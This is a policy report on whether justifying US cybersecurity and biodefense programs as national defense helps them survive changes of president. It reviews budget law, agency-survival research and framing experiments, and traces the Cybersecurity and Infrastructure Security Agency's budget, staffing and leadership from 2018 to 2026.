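# Durability of security-framed cybersecurity and biodefense programs across US administrations

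## What security framing is and how a program's durability is measured

Since the late 1990s the United States has built federal programs to protect against attacks on computer networks and the infrastructure that depends on them, and against disease outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. They include a civilian cybersecurity agency, funds that buy drugs and vaccines for use after a biological attack, White House pandemic offices, and laws on chemical plants and the sharing of cyber threat data. Presidents and legislators of both parties have justified most of these programs as national defense. This justification appeals partly because people expect a new president to hesitate to cut the country's defenses, even though he may readily undo his predecessor's health or consumer policy.

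This report examines whether a new president leaves a program alone because it is presented as defense, and whether the program remains safe if a president who once supported it changes his mind. The expectation that a security justification protects a program now also figures in debates about artificial intelligence, where some new federal measures have such a justification. The older cybersecurity and biodefense programs offer the closest thing to a track record.

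### A matter of degree

Security framing, or the "defense label," means justifying a program mainly as protection against attack or another threat to the nation, rather than as health, safety or consumer policy. The label describes the argument for a program more than its daily work. Buying smallpox vaccine is much the same job as buying measles vaccine, but officials usually justify the first by the threat of an attack and the second by the ordinary burden of disease.

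Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, is justified entirely as defense. It pays for medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents that the Secretary of Homeland Security has found to be a material threat to the population. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department's office for funding such countermeasures, has a mixed justification because its founding law covers pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases as well as deliberate attacks. The Vaccines for Children program, created in 1993, buys routine vaccines for children whose families cannot afford them and is justified only as public health.

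Many programs are framed partly around security and partly around other goals, and their defenders shift emphasis with the audience. The best indicators of a program's framing are the title and stated purposes of its founding law, the department that houses it, and the case officials make for it at budget time. When these conflict, the program is only partly security-framed.

### How a program weakens without repeal

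Repeal is the most visible way to end a program, so it is often the least attractive. Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, notes that Congress may instead amend a program, underfund it or cut off its money altogether. Large laws can shrink this way while keeping their names. Scheffler (2024) found that Congress and the courts had repealed or scaled back several of the most consequential parts of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, some before they took effect and others with very little public notice.

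Congress authorizes and funds programs through separate laws. An authorization creates a program or permits it to operate, and an appropriation gives it money, usually for one year. An authorization provides no funds by itself (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, Congressional Research Service). Congress may appropriate less than the authorized amount, or nothing, even where the authorizing law names a minimum. The agency then keeps its legal duties but lacks the means to perform them, and it may not transfer money from another account unless a law allows it.

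The president starts the annual funding process with a budget request, but Congress can enact far more or less than he asks for. An advance appropriation, which is money Congress approves now for use in later fiscal years, partly protects a program from this yearly uncertainty.

Some authorizations are permanent, while others contain a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Saturno cites 1965 testimony in which the federal budget director estimated that 95 percent of programs, excluding one-time projects, had long-term or indefinite authorization at the end of the Second World War; twenty years later, almost a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal. A program can continue after its funding authority lapses if Congress still appropriates money for it. House and Senate rules require authorization first, but the chambers can waive them, and the appropriation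 itself is a sufficient legal basis for the program to continue. A sunset does more damage when a law's value lies in a power or a legal protection, such as immunity from lawsuits for companies that share data on cyber threats, because an appropriation doesn't replace that protection or power.

After Congress appropriates money, the executive branch still has to spend it. *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, defines impoundment as any action or inaction by which the executive delays or withholds enacted funds. The 1974 act of that name allows two forms. A deferral postpones spending for one of a few reasons listed in the act and cannot run past the end of the fiscal year. A rescission is a proposal to cancel the money, for policy or any other reason. The president may hold the funds for 45 days of continuous congressional session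 while Congress considers the proposal, and must then release them unless Congress has approved the cancellation.

Budget lawyers call a rescission request a pocket rescission when it arrives so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress's 45 days to consider it are over. In late September 2026 President Trump proposed to cancel $810 million in this way, according to *The Topline* (2026), an appropriations newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. GAO concluded within days that the act gives him no power to hold funds past their expiry, according to the Associated Press (Freking, *Watchdog says Trump can’t cancel $800M in spending approved by Congress*). The White House budget office disagrees, arguing that Congress expressly stopped deferrals from running into the next fiscal year but wrote no such limit for rescissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket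 Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*.

The courts have not settled whether pocket rescissions are lawful. Steptoe notes that the Supreme Court let a $4.9 billion pocket rescission of foreign aid proceed in 2025 without ruling on that question. CBS News reported that the Court did so partly because the government had made a sufficient showing that the 1974 act bars the private plaintiffs' suit. GAO can sue to release funds, but in practice it relies on agencies to comply voluntarily, according to Brookings.

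A defense label does not formally protect a program from a pocket rescission. Cato Institute's *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* warns that a later Democratic administration could use one to cut national defense funding. The label might even hurt a program in court, since Freking reports that the president's authority over foreign affairs weighed heavily in the 2025 order. It is unclear whether judges would show the same deference on a domestic cyber or vaccine program.

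Staff positions have weaker protection than funding. GAO's list of decisions shows that in July 2025 it found no violation of the act in staff cuts at three oversight offices of the Department of Homeland Security. Six weeks earlier, GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) found that a small grant-making agency had broken the law by withholding grants and other funds. An administration can therefore cut an agency's staff without necessarily committing the violation that withholding its grants would be.

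The president mostly controls who leads an agency and whether the post is filled. The president nominates the heads of the larger agencies and the Senate confirms them, so either can leave a post vacant by not acting. An acting official may run the agency in the meantime, within limits set by a 1998 law on vacancies. The agency head controls much of the mission, and can drop one line of work and move the staff to another without changing the founding law, if that law leaves enough discretion.

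Programs that rest on the president's own authority are even easier to change. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) defines an executive order as a written directive by which a president shapes policy. No statute grants a general power to issue one, but officials and courts accept that power as inherent in the office. A successor can revoke an order as quickly as it was issued. Wilhelm quotes an adviser to George W. Bush calling one such measure an order "that future presidents have to repeal or live with." An order also provides no funding, and Saturno notes that under House rules it does not count as an authorization for appropriations unless it derives from a statute. Directorates of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, are less durable than executive orders. They are staff units that the president can create, merge or close without asking Congress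 or publishing anything.

### Five measures of durability

Durability is how much of a program remains after the president or the president's priorities change. Different people control different parts of a program, so describing it only as "survived" or "ended" leaves out most of what happens. It is better to measure five things separately: legal existence, money, staff, leadership and function (the work the program delivers).

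Suppose Congress creates a Harbor Cyber Office, a permanent agency that inspects ports' computer systems. In its first year, the office spends $200 million, employs 400 people under a confirmed director, and completes 250 inspections. In the fifth year, a new president requests $60 million for the office. Congress enacts $180 million, but the office spends only $100 million. Most of the staff accept offers to resign. The director leaves in February, an acting official takes over, and the remaining inspectors move to other duties.

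| Measure | Who mainly controls it | Year 1 | Year 5 | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Congress and the president, through legislation | Founding law in force | Founding law in force | 100% |
| Money | Congress votes it, the executive spends it | $200 million spent | $100 million spent | 50% |
| Staff | Agency, department and White House | 400 people | 100 people | 25% |
| Leadership | President, with the Senate for confirmed posts | Confirmed director for 12 months | Confirmed director for 2 months | 17% |
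| Function | Agency head, within the law | 250 inspections | 10 inspections | 4% |

A defender of the administration could truthfully say that the law is still in force and that Congress provided 90 percent of the old budget, but a port manager would notice that inspections had nearly stopped. The five scores should not be averaged, because the result, 39 percent, describes neither experience.

Real agencies come close to this pattern. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a health research funder with no defense label, still existed in law in autumn 2026, but most of its staff had gone, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*. In the same article, an official of AcademyHealth, a nonprofit that represents health researchers, said the agency had issued no new research grants in 18 months. He advocates for the field, but GAO separately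 found that the health department had unlawfully withheld $78 million of the agency's grant money.

Conversely, the National Biological Service scores zero on the first measure but rather well on the last. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, describes how Congress abolished it as an independent agency after 1995, while most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

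Spending comparisons should use constant prices and avoid a baseline from an emergency year, which would make any later budget look like a steep cut. Staff counts leave out contractors. Function is the hardest of the five to measure, because the outcome that matters, an attack or epidemic that did not happen, leaves no record. Evaluators can count inspections completed, warnings issued and doses delivered instead, but an agency can keep these counts high by choosing easier tasks.

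### The programs

The main cybersecurity and biodefense programs differ widely in legal basis, as their origins show.

| Program | Created | President | Legal basis | Stated threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure protection policy | 1998 | Clinton | Presidential directive | Cyber and physical attack on power, finance and communications |
| Project BioShield | 2004 | G. W. Bush | Statute | Biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack |
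| BARDA | 2006 | G. W. Bush | Statute | The same attacks, pandemic influenza, new diseases |
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | 2006 | G. W. Bush | Provision in an appropriations act, with a sunset clause | Terrorist attack on chemical plants or theft from them |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | 2015 | Obama | Statute with a sunset clause | Cyberattack on companies and government |
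| NSC directorate for global health security and biodefense | 2016 | Obama | Presidential decision | Epidemics, natural or deliberate |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 2018 | Trump | Statute | Cyber and physical attack on federal networks and infrastructure |
| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) | 2022 | Biden | Statute | Pandemics and other biological threats |

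CISA can refer to either the agency created in 2018 or the act passed in 2015. This report uses "CISA" for the agency and "the information-sharing law" for the act.

### Why survival alone proves little

Most programs in the table are backed by statute. Several were also created with bipartisan support, and some pay contractors who have a strong incentive to lobby for continued funding. Any of these can sustain a program without the security label, so a program's longevity does not show that the label was effective.

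Suppose that eight of ten programs with a defense label rest on a statute, compared with three of ten programs without the label. Suppose also that the label has no effect, and that a program has a 90 percent chance of surviving a change of president if it has a statute and a 50 percent chance if it does not. On average, 8.2 of the labeled programs and 6.2 of the others will survive. An observer who compared the two groups would credit the label with a 20-point advantage that comes entirely from the statutes.

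The assumption about statutes has some support. Lewis studied 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that those created by statute faced about half the termination risk of those created by executive action. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party than the one in power at the agency's creation. He left out offices too small for the government's official manual, so his figures offer little evidence about units the size of an NSC directorate.

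Controlling for the statute does not fully solve the problem, because the label may have helped to win the statute. If legislators passed a permanent law only because its sponsors spoke of terrorism, the label protected the program through the law, and a comparison restricted to programs with statutes would miss that effect. The claim that a defense label helps a program acquire strong legal and financial foundations is separate from the claim that it adds protection once they are in place, and the evidence may support only one of them.

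In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that people think government programs are immortal because they see the ones that lasted and forget the ones that ended. He also said that programs are most vulnerable in their first ten years. A fair test of security framing therefore has to include programs that ended and account for each program's age. It also has to account for programs that adopt the security label late, when they are already in trouble, because they would make the label look weaker than it is.

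Several kinds of evidence can narrow the uncertainty. Survey experiments can change the wording of a justification while holding the program constant, but they measure opinion, not what a president does. Statistical studies of many agencies can separate the effects of legal form from those of party and age. Comparing programs with similar laws but different labels gives more direct evidence, as does tracking one program under successive presidents. The annual gap between the president's budget request and the amount Congress enacts is especially useful. If a president asks for a deep cut to a defense-labeled program and Congress restores the money, the label did not restrain the president, though it may have influenced legislators.

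## What theory, statistics and experiments say about defense labels and program survival

Political scientists use "securitization" to mean recasting a policy problem as a danger to the nation. The main source of the idea is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who argue that a problem becomes a security matter through persuasion, whatever the size of the underlying danger. A speaker with authority claims that something threatens the survival of the state, its people or something else the audience values, and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim.

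Securitization theory mainly explains how an issue moves outside normal political bargaining, but two of its ideas are relevant to whether programs last. First, Buzan and his coauthors distinguish one-off securitization from an institutionalized kind, in which a threat recurs so often that the state keeps standing organizations and budgets for it and officials no longer have to argue the case again. Military defense is the usual example. Second, they argue that an issue can return to ordinary politics, which they usually consider the better outcome.

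Biodefense officials have to argue more often than cybersecurity officials that the threat is serious. Intrusions into computer networks happen constantly, but since the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the United States has had no biological attack on that scale. Biodefense officials also depend on the president, who is usually the most prominent speaker on national threats and can stop making the argument at any time. If the theory is right, a defense label helps least when the president has lost interest in the program.

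### How a label might protect a program

A defense label can win votes from legislators who favor military spending and would otherwise see a civilian office as more bureaucracy. These votes matter because laws with support from both parties last longer. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found in their book *Congress in Reverse* that a law the whole majority party passed alone was more likely to face repeal than one that half of each party supported. The label may win fewer of these votes than it once did, since several studies of roll calls found that foreign policy has become less bipartisan.

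Fear of blame gives presidents a separate reason for caution. If a president cuts a cyber agency and a major attack follows a year later, his opponents can blame the cut. Voters also hold the president more responsible for foreign and defense policy than they hold any single legislator, as Canes-Wrone, Howell and Lewis point out in *Toward a Broader Understanding of Presidential Power* (2008). But the cut would hurt the president only if voters connected it with the attack and the attack came soon enough to affect him. Patashnik says that people focus much more on the present than on the later consequences of a past government action.

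Contractors may be a stronger protection, because they watch a program closely whether or not the public does. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik found that reforms last longer after enactment when they create supporters with a stake in them and lead firms or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse. A drug company that builds a production line for a government vaccine order has made such an investment. An office that coordinates agencies or writes plans gives no company a comparable stake. When contracts protect a program, the defense label matters only if it helped to win them.

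Security programs sometimes escape cuts that apply to the rest of the government. The hiring freeze that President Trump ordered in January 2025 exempted posts related to national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. Whoever defines such an exemption decides what it covers, so a civilian agency with a defense justification may or may not qualify. Exemptions are also not automatic, and Congress designed the across-the-board budget cuts of 2013 to take equal amounts from defense and nondefense spending.

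### How a label might expose a program

Congress gives presidents more freedom over security than over most other subjects. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that it had delegated the most authority, with the fewest constraints, in foreign affairs and in space and technology, according to Canes-Wrone and colleagues. Howell found in earlier work that legislators were less likely to amend or overturn a president's unilateral directives on foreign policy than those on domestic policy. Presidents can use this freedom to build up programs they support, or to reassign the staff or narrow the mission of programs they dislike.

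Secrecy weakens a program's outside defenders. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican congressman, complained in 2006 that Congress should not have to "play Twenty Questions" to learn about the Bush administration's antiterrorism programs. If legislators on the relevant committees struggle to find out what a program does, outside groups can hardly judge the harm of losing it. Even without secrecy, prevention is difficult to defend. Patashnik says it is much harder to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease than around benefits people can see, such as Social Security payments.

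When officials justify a program by citing a threat, the program also depends on people continuing to feel threatened. After years without an attack, voters and budget officials cannot easily tell whether the program works, the enemy has lost interest, or the danger was never large. Routine health or consumer programs have less of this problem because they deliver something every year.

A defense label can both protect a program and make it vulnerable, because most of the protective mechanisms operate through Congress and most of those that make it vulnerable operate inside the executive branch. A program with the label might keep its founding law and most of its appropriation while losing many of its staff and much of its work.

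### What the survival studies measured

Researchers who study how long agencies last usually work with a hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. Suppose a government opens 100 offices. Ten close in the first year, nine in the second and four in the third. The hazard rate is 10 percent in both the first year (10 of 100) and the second (9 of the 90 still open), then falls to about 5 percent in the third (4 of 81).

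Many agencies still exist when the researcher stops collecting data, so their end dates are unknown. Unlike a simple count of terminations, a hazard model uses the years these agencies have already survived, without assuming anything precise about how much longer they will last.

The belief that agencies almost never die owes much to *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman 1976), which compared the organizations inside the executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the earlier group had disappeared, roughly 15 percent in half a century, or about 0.3 percent a year. The book's tables sort the organizations by department, by the legal instrument that created them and by presidential term, but the department only roughly indicates whether an organization's work had a security purpose.

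Lewis objected that this design favored survivors. An agency founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950 would appear in neither of Kaufman's two years. Lewis's own data on agencies founded from 1946 onward include such cases and show a much higher death rate. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The 251 deaths over 6,550 agency-years imply an average hazard of about 3.8 percent a year.

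Small changes in an agency's annual risk of termination add up. At 3.8 percent a year, an agency has a 73 percent chance of lasting eight years. If the risk is 67 percent higher, as Lewis found under a president of the opposing party, the chance falls to 59 percent.

The risk rises further when an agency's founders lose control of both branches. Lewis estimates that a shift from unified control by one party to unified control by the other raises the hazard by 236 percent. He appears to have added the separate effects, but effects multiply in the type of model he used, so his coefficients imply a hazard nearly five times the baseline.

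Lewis's finding on war is the most relevant to defense labels. During the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars, the hazard of termination was about two and a half times its peacetime level, which Lewis attributes to presidents rearranging the government to mobilize. An agency can therefore be at greater risk during a security emergency, even if the threat makes its work seem more important. Some of these terminations were mergers, because Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all change, even when its staff continue elsewhere. He did not include a variable for defense or security agencies, so his estimates can't be used to tell whether their wartime risk was higher or lower than that of other agencies.

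An agency may face its greatest risk of termination some years after its creation. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) assumes that creating an agency is risky and that ending one is costly and irreversible. Politicians therefore have reason to wait and learn from an agency's failures before they act, so the risk of termination can rise for some years before it falls. Ragusa and Birkhead found a similar pattern for laws, with the probability of repeal rising from signing until about ten years later. In 2026, CISA, created in 2018, is still within that period, while BARDA, created in 2006, passed it in about 2016.

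One agency may run dozens of programs. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003 and separated termination from restructuring. It argues that Congress is most likely to transform, cut or end an inherited program when its party makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that enacted it. Patashnik, describing the results to the Niskanen Center, said that a program in its first decade faces a 1 percent chance of termination each year and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either ending or changing form. About 15 percent end within 20 years. The data exclude defense programs, so they can't be used to compare programs with and without a defense label.

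Stuart Kasdin, a budget scholar, told the Niskanen Center that programs dependent on annual appropriations have shorter lives than entitlements or tax breaks. He was surprised that grants, health programs and science programs also ended sooner than others, because their users need to plan ahead. BARDA pays for health research from annual appropriations, so it has several of these disadvantages whatever its label. In *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, Kasdin and McCann (2022) combined a survey of budget officials with White House budget data and found that the president's budget request and changes in party control of Congress both affect which programs end. A request to eliminate a program therefore endangers it, even though Congress can refuse.

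New presidents regularly revoke their predecessors' executive orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year and amended eight, according to *Between Two Fires*. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's and amended four, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's and amended two. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) applies survival analysis to orders issued from 1937 to 2013 and explains how long they lasted by each order's fixed features and the changing political climate. The abstract reports no separate result for security orders. The study also leaves out national security directives, which presidents often use for cybersecurity and biodefense policy, including the 1998 policy on critical infrastructure.

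A count of revocations can mislead in both directions. A 1986 order by Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier orders, about 23 percent of all revocations in the original data. The White House described them as obsolete or inactive, so their revocation is weak evidence of political hostility. *Executive Action that Lasts*, which extends the data to 2021, argues that some orders produce results that a successor can no longer reverse, even by revoking the order. One possible example is an order that led a department to build a laboratory.

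*The Politics of Agency Death* examined British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies their predecessors had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close. This supports the view that good performance, even in defense, offers limited protection from a new leader who wants to make a visible change.

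| What the researchers followed | Period | Approximate chance of ending per year | Treatment of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations in executive departments in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 0.3% | Sorted by department, not by purpose |
| Agencies founded after 1945 | 1946–1997 | 3.8% | No separate variable |
| Domestic programs | 1971–2003 | 1% in the first decade | Defense programs left out |
| Executive orders | 1937–2013 | Not comparable | No separate result in the abstract |

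The first two annual rates are simple averages from the published totals. They differ more than tenfold because each author counted different things. None of the agency or program studies separates security work from other work. Most of the material for a comparison exists, since Canes-Wrone and her coauthors later sorted much the same postwar agencies into two groups, "foreign or defense" and "domestic", but they used the groups to study how agencies are designed rather than how long they last.

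### The two presidencies

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in "The Two Presidencies" (1966) that US presidents have more power over foreign affairs than over domestic matters. He found that Congress enacted 65 percent of presidents' foreign policy initiatives and 40 percent of their domestic ones between 1948 and 1964. Many later scholars tested the idea on roll-call votes and found little support for it. Wildavsky eventually concluded that the pattern had reflected the shared values of the 1950s.

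Canes-Wrone and colleagues revived the thesis with an explanation for these failures. They argue that presidents have three advantages in foreign and defense policy:

- They can act first, and Congress then finds a military or diplomatic action hard to reverse.
- They have better information than Congress, which in domestic policy can turn to interest groups and to its members' own districts.
- They have more to gain or lose, because foreign policy affects presidential elections more than congressional ones.

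Legislators often let such an opponent decide, so the dispute never reaches a vote. Congress passed 162 foreign policy laws in 1947–48 but only 44 in 1995–96. Roll-call records therefore cover only the disputes that Congress chose to bring to a vote.

The three researchers therefore looked at annual appropriations, which Congress cannot easily delegate. Their data contain 607 observations from fiscal years 1969 to 2000, each covering one agency in one year. For each observation, they compared the percentage change in funding the president requested with the percentage change Congress enacted, and they counted a smaller gap as greater presidential success. They controlled for the deficit, war, party control of Congress and, in one version, the individual president.

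The gap between the president's request and the enacted amount was about 8 percentage points smaller for foreign and defense agencies, or $80 million for an agency with a $1 billion budget. Presidents gain about as much when their party controls both chambers of Congress, 7 to 10 points by the study's estimate.

The finding that presidents get closer to the budgets they request for defense agencies applies to cuts as well as increases, although it is usually read as good news for defense programs because presidents usually want to fund them. Suppose a president asks to cut two $1 billion agencies, one domestic and one defense, by 20 percent each. Congress cuts the domestic agency by 5 percent, to $950 million, which is 15 points less than the president requested. If the gap between the requested and actual cuts is 8 points smaller for the defense agency, it loses 13 percent and ends with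 $870 million, $80 million less than the domestic agency.

This is an extrapolation, because the published estimate combines requests for more money with requests for less. It is consistent with a secondary result of the study, that large deficits made presidents less successful when they wanted to spend more but had no effect otherwise. The model's typical error was about 27 points, more than three times the effect of the foreign and defense category, so it predicts little about one agency in one year.

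A second test covered 407 agencies founded between 1946 and 2000, of which 98 dealt with foreign affairs or defense. It counted four features that make an agency easier for a president to direct: a single head instead of a commission, no rule requiring a balance of parties among appointees, no fixed terms, and a place in the cabinet or the president's executive office. With other factors held at their averages, foreign and defense agencies were 27 percentage points more likely than other agencies to have all four.

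The attacks of September 11, 2001 helped to produce a permanent Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, with a design that made it easier for later presidents to change. Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed a new department after the attacks, while President George W. Bush initially preferred the White House office he had set up on his own authority. When Bush accepted a department, he insisted on more control over its staff, spending and information than Lieberman's bill provided. Republican gains in the 2002 elections settled the dispute in his favor, and the law included exemptions from the usual civil service protections.

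The link between presidential control of an agency and the agency's termination needs its own evidence. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) asked whether agencies insulated from the president outlast others. If they do, the presidential control typical of security agencies makes them somewhat less durable. A statute can offset part of this disadvantage. In the 2008 study, agencies that Congress created by law were about 40 percentage points less likely to have all four features of presidential control.

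It is unclear how far these results apply to civilian security programs. The study used the categories of a 1990 budget law, under which "foreign and defense" included Pentagon procurement and personnel, State Department operations and foreign military aid. A vaccine fund inside the health department would have counted as domestic, even if its supporters justified it as protection against terrorism. The data are therefore better evidence of how defense institutions fare than of how a defense justification affects programs elsewhere. The results were similar when the researchers tested a version with a mixed category that included the Coast Guard and the Atomic Energy Commission. The data also end in 2000, before most of the programs examined here were founded.

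The president's advantages probably shrink when a security program operates at home. Hospitals, utilities, drug companies and state governments can tell Congress what a cyber or biodefense program does for them. Canes-Wrone and her coauthors note that when Congress challenges a president on foreign policy, the dispute often has a domestic side, as with base closings or weapons programs. Civilian programs with local recipients should therefore have far more defenders in Congress than a small White House staff with no contracts or field offices.

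According to the thesis, looking only at average survival can also be misleading. If a label amplifies the effect of a president's preferences, labeled programs will grow faster under presidents who support them and shrink faster under those who oppose them. The two effects could cancel out in a long-run average even though the label made each program less predictable.

### What framing experiments can show

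Some supporters of a defense label expect it to win over people who would reject the same program if it were justified another way. In the best-known survey experiment on this question, *A Public Health Frame Arouses Hopeful Emotions about Climate Change* (2012), Teresa Myers and colleagues used an online survey of 1,127 US residents from December 2010. Each person read a randomly assigned news article that presented climate change as a risk to the environment, public health or national security and described the benefits of action.

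The health article was the most likely to produce hope and other emotions associated with support for climate policy. The security article may have backfired among people who doubted or dismissed climate change, some of whom reacted with anger. Myers and her coauthors divided respondents into six groups by their views on climate change, not by party, but the doubtful and dismissive groups lean conservative. These are the people a security argument should attract if it works by appealing to hawks.

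The result may not transfer to cybersecurity or biodefense. Some readers may have found the link between climate and national security far-fetched or suspected an attempt to manipulate them, whereas a foreign attack on a power grid is clearly a security threat. Still, the experiment shows that a security justification can reduce support as well as increase it, and that a health justification, which biodefense programs could also use, sometimes works better.

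Even a large effect in such an experiment would be weak evidence about whether a program will survive for ten years. Respondents react to one article minutes after reading it, without hearing the other side, while a real program faces years of competing arguments. Their emotional reactions are also only indirectly related to votes on appropriations. And the public rarely decides whether a program survives, since few voters know what BARDA is.

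Patashnik similarly considers opinion polls unreliable predictors of a law's long-term fate. Many policies are complex and attract little attention, so people have no settled view when Congress votes. He thinks organized groups matter more in the long run because they notice benefits and costs even when these are well hidden. He makes an exception for prominent issues. From the start, people liked the Affordable Care Act's ban on charging more for existing illnesses and disliked its requirement to buy insurance. The ban survived, but Congress later removed the penalty that enforced the requirement. Cyber and biodefense programs rarely attract that much attention except just after an attack or outbreak.

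### Predictions the case records can test

The theories lead to different expectations about what happens to a defense-labeled program when a president turns against it.

- **Budget requests.** If fear of blame restrains presidents, they should seldom request deep cuts to labeled programs, even those that an opponent created. Frequent requests of this kind would count against the idea.
- **Enacted money.** If hawkish legislators and contractors protect a program, Congress should restore most of what the president tries to cut, and should do so more fully where companies or local institutions receive the money. The two presidencies thesis implies the opposite, with enacted amounts closer to the president's request than for similar programs without the label.
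- **Staff, leadership and function.** If presidential discretion is the main danger, losses should appear here first and run deeper than losses in law or money.
- **General cuts.** If the label earns an exemption, hiring freezes and mass departures should affect labeled civilian agencies less than their neighbors.
- **Time since the last emergency.** If support depends on a felt threat, funding should rise after an attack or outbreak and then decline, and laws with sunset clauses should be more likely to lapse in quiet years.
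- **Party turnover.** If the label adds nothing, labeled programs should suffer from a change of party about as much as others with the same legal basis, funding and age.

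## CISA's staff, budget and leadership from 2018 to 2026

CISA has had the same founding law and defense justification since President Trump created it in 2018, but President Biden enlarged the agency and Trump cut it in his second term. CISA is therefore an unusually direct test of whether a defense label restrains a president who has changed his mind. The test is imperfect because the agency also took on new work, some of which turned Trump against it.

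### Creation and growth

Before 2018, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity unit was called the National Protection and Programs Directorate. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act turned the directorate into CISA, an operating agency with a Senate-confirmed director. The House passed the bill by voice vote in December 2017, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in October 2018. The House accepted the Senate's version in November, again without a recorded vote. When Trump signed it on November 16, he named hostile states, cybercriminals and other malicious actors as the threats.

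CISA had a statute, no sunset clause, and support from both parties, all of which help an agency last. But Congress passed the law without a recorded vote, so its near-unanimous support was weak evidence of how hard anyone would fight for the agency later. The law also left CISA easy for a president to direct. The agency has all four features of presidential control that Canes-Wrone and her coauthors counted, including a single head with no fixed term.

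CISA's annual funding grew after its first change of president, from about $2 billion in fiscal 2021 to about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2023. The Senate confirmed Biden's nominee for director, Jen Easterly, without opposition in July 2021. Two emergencies helped the agency. In late 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered federal networks through software from the company SolarWinds, and in May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut a fuel line that supplies much of the East Coast. The growth fits the expectation that funding rises after a visible attack, but it departs from the usual pattern of partisan risk because CISA prospered under the party that had not created it.

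### The 2020 election and the censorship charge

When CISA was created in 2018, it inherited the Department of Homeland Security's election work. The department had classed voting systems as critical infrastructure, alongside power grids and dams, in January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 campaign. CISA helped state and local officials find weaknesses in their equipment and share warnings. It also worked to counter false information about elections, at first mainly from foreign sources. During the 2020 campaign, it ran a web page that corrected rumors about voting and sent social media companies posts that election officials had reported as false.

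Publicly correcting claims about voting machines carried a different political risk from securing them against hackers, because it could put an agency in conflict with an American politician.

After the 2020 election, Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, publicized a joint statement by election officials calling it the "most secure in American history." Trump, who was claiming that fraud had cost him the presidency, fired Krebs on November 17. State and local election officials from both parties have often praised the agency, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, *Trump’s pick to lead an agency protecting US elections* (2026). But Trump and his allies remain angry about its efforts to counter misinformation about the election and the coronavirus pandemic.

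This anger later led Republicans in Congress to accuse CISA of violating the First Amendment by pressing social media companies to remove lawful speech. Two states and several individuals sued, and a federal appeals court restricted the agency's contacts with the companies. The Supreme Court reversed that order in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue. It did not decide whether officials had violated the Constitution.

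In April 2025, three months into his second term, Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs and a review of CISA's activities over the previous six years. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios) cites a person familiar with the president's thinking, who said that when Trump hears the agency's name he thinks of "some guy he'd never heard of" vouching for the 2020 election, not of chemical plants or hydroelectric dams. This is one anonymous account, but it matches Trump's public actions. If it's accurate, the defense label could not have restrained him, because he did not see CISA mainly as a defense agency.

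### A security argument for a smaller agency

The White House asked Congress to cut CISA by about $495 million in fiscal 2026, roughly a sixth of its budget. In its budget summary, it promised to return CISA to its "core mission" of defending federal networks and protecting critical infrastructure, and it accused the agency's misinformation programs of violating the First Amendment, but it did not claim that cyberattacks had become less dangerous. Officials also complained of bureaucratic overreach and politicization, according to Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce*.

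The administration was therefore using national defense to justify cutting part of an agency that was itself justified as national defense. It argued that work on elections and public speech had taken attention from the real threat, and that ending this work would make the country safer. It is hard to rebut this argument by insisting that cybersecurity is national security, because the administration agrees.

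Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, attributed the planned cuts to the end of election security and misinformation work. But Federal News Network, which covers the civil service, found that election work accounted for only 14 positions and about $40 million, or about 1 percent of the positions and 8 percent of the money the administration wanted to cut.

Most of the reduction fell elsewhere, as the positions in each division show.

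| Division | Funded positions in 2025 | Requested for fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | 343 | 325 | −5% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,267 | 1,063 | −16% |
| Emergency communications | 104 | 80 | −23% |
| Mission support | 788 | 570 | −28% |
| Integrated operations | 827 | 500 | −40% |
| Risk management operations | 179 | 58 | −68% |
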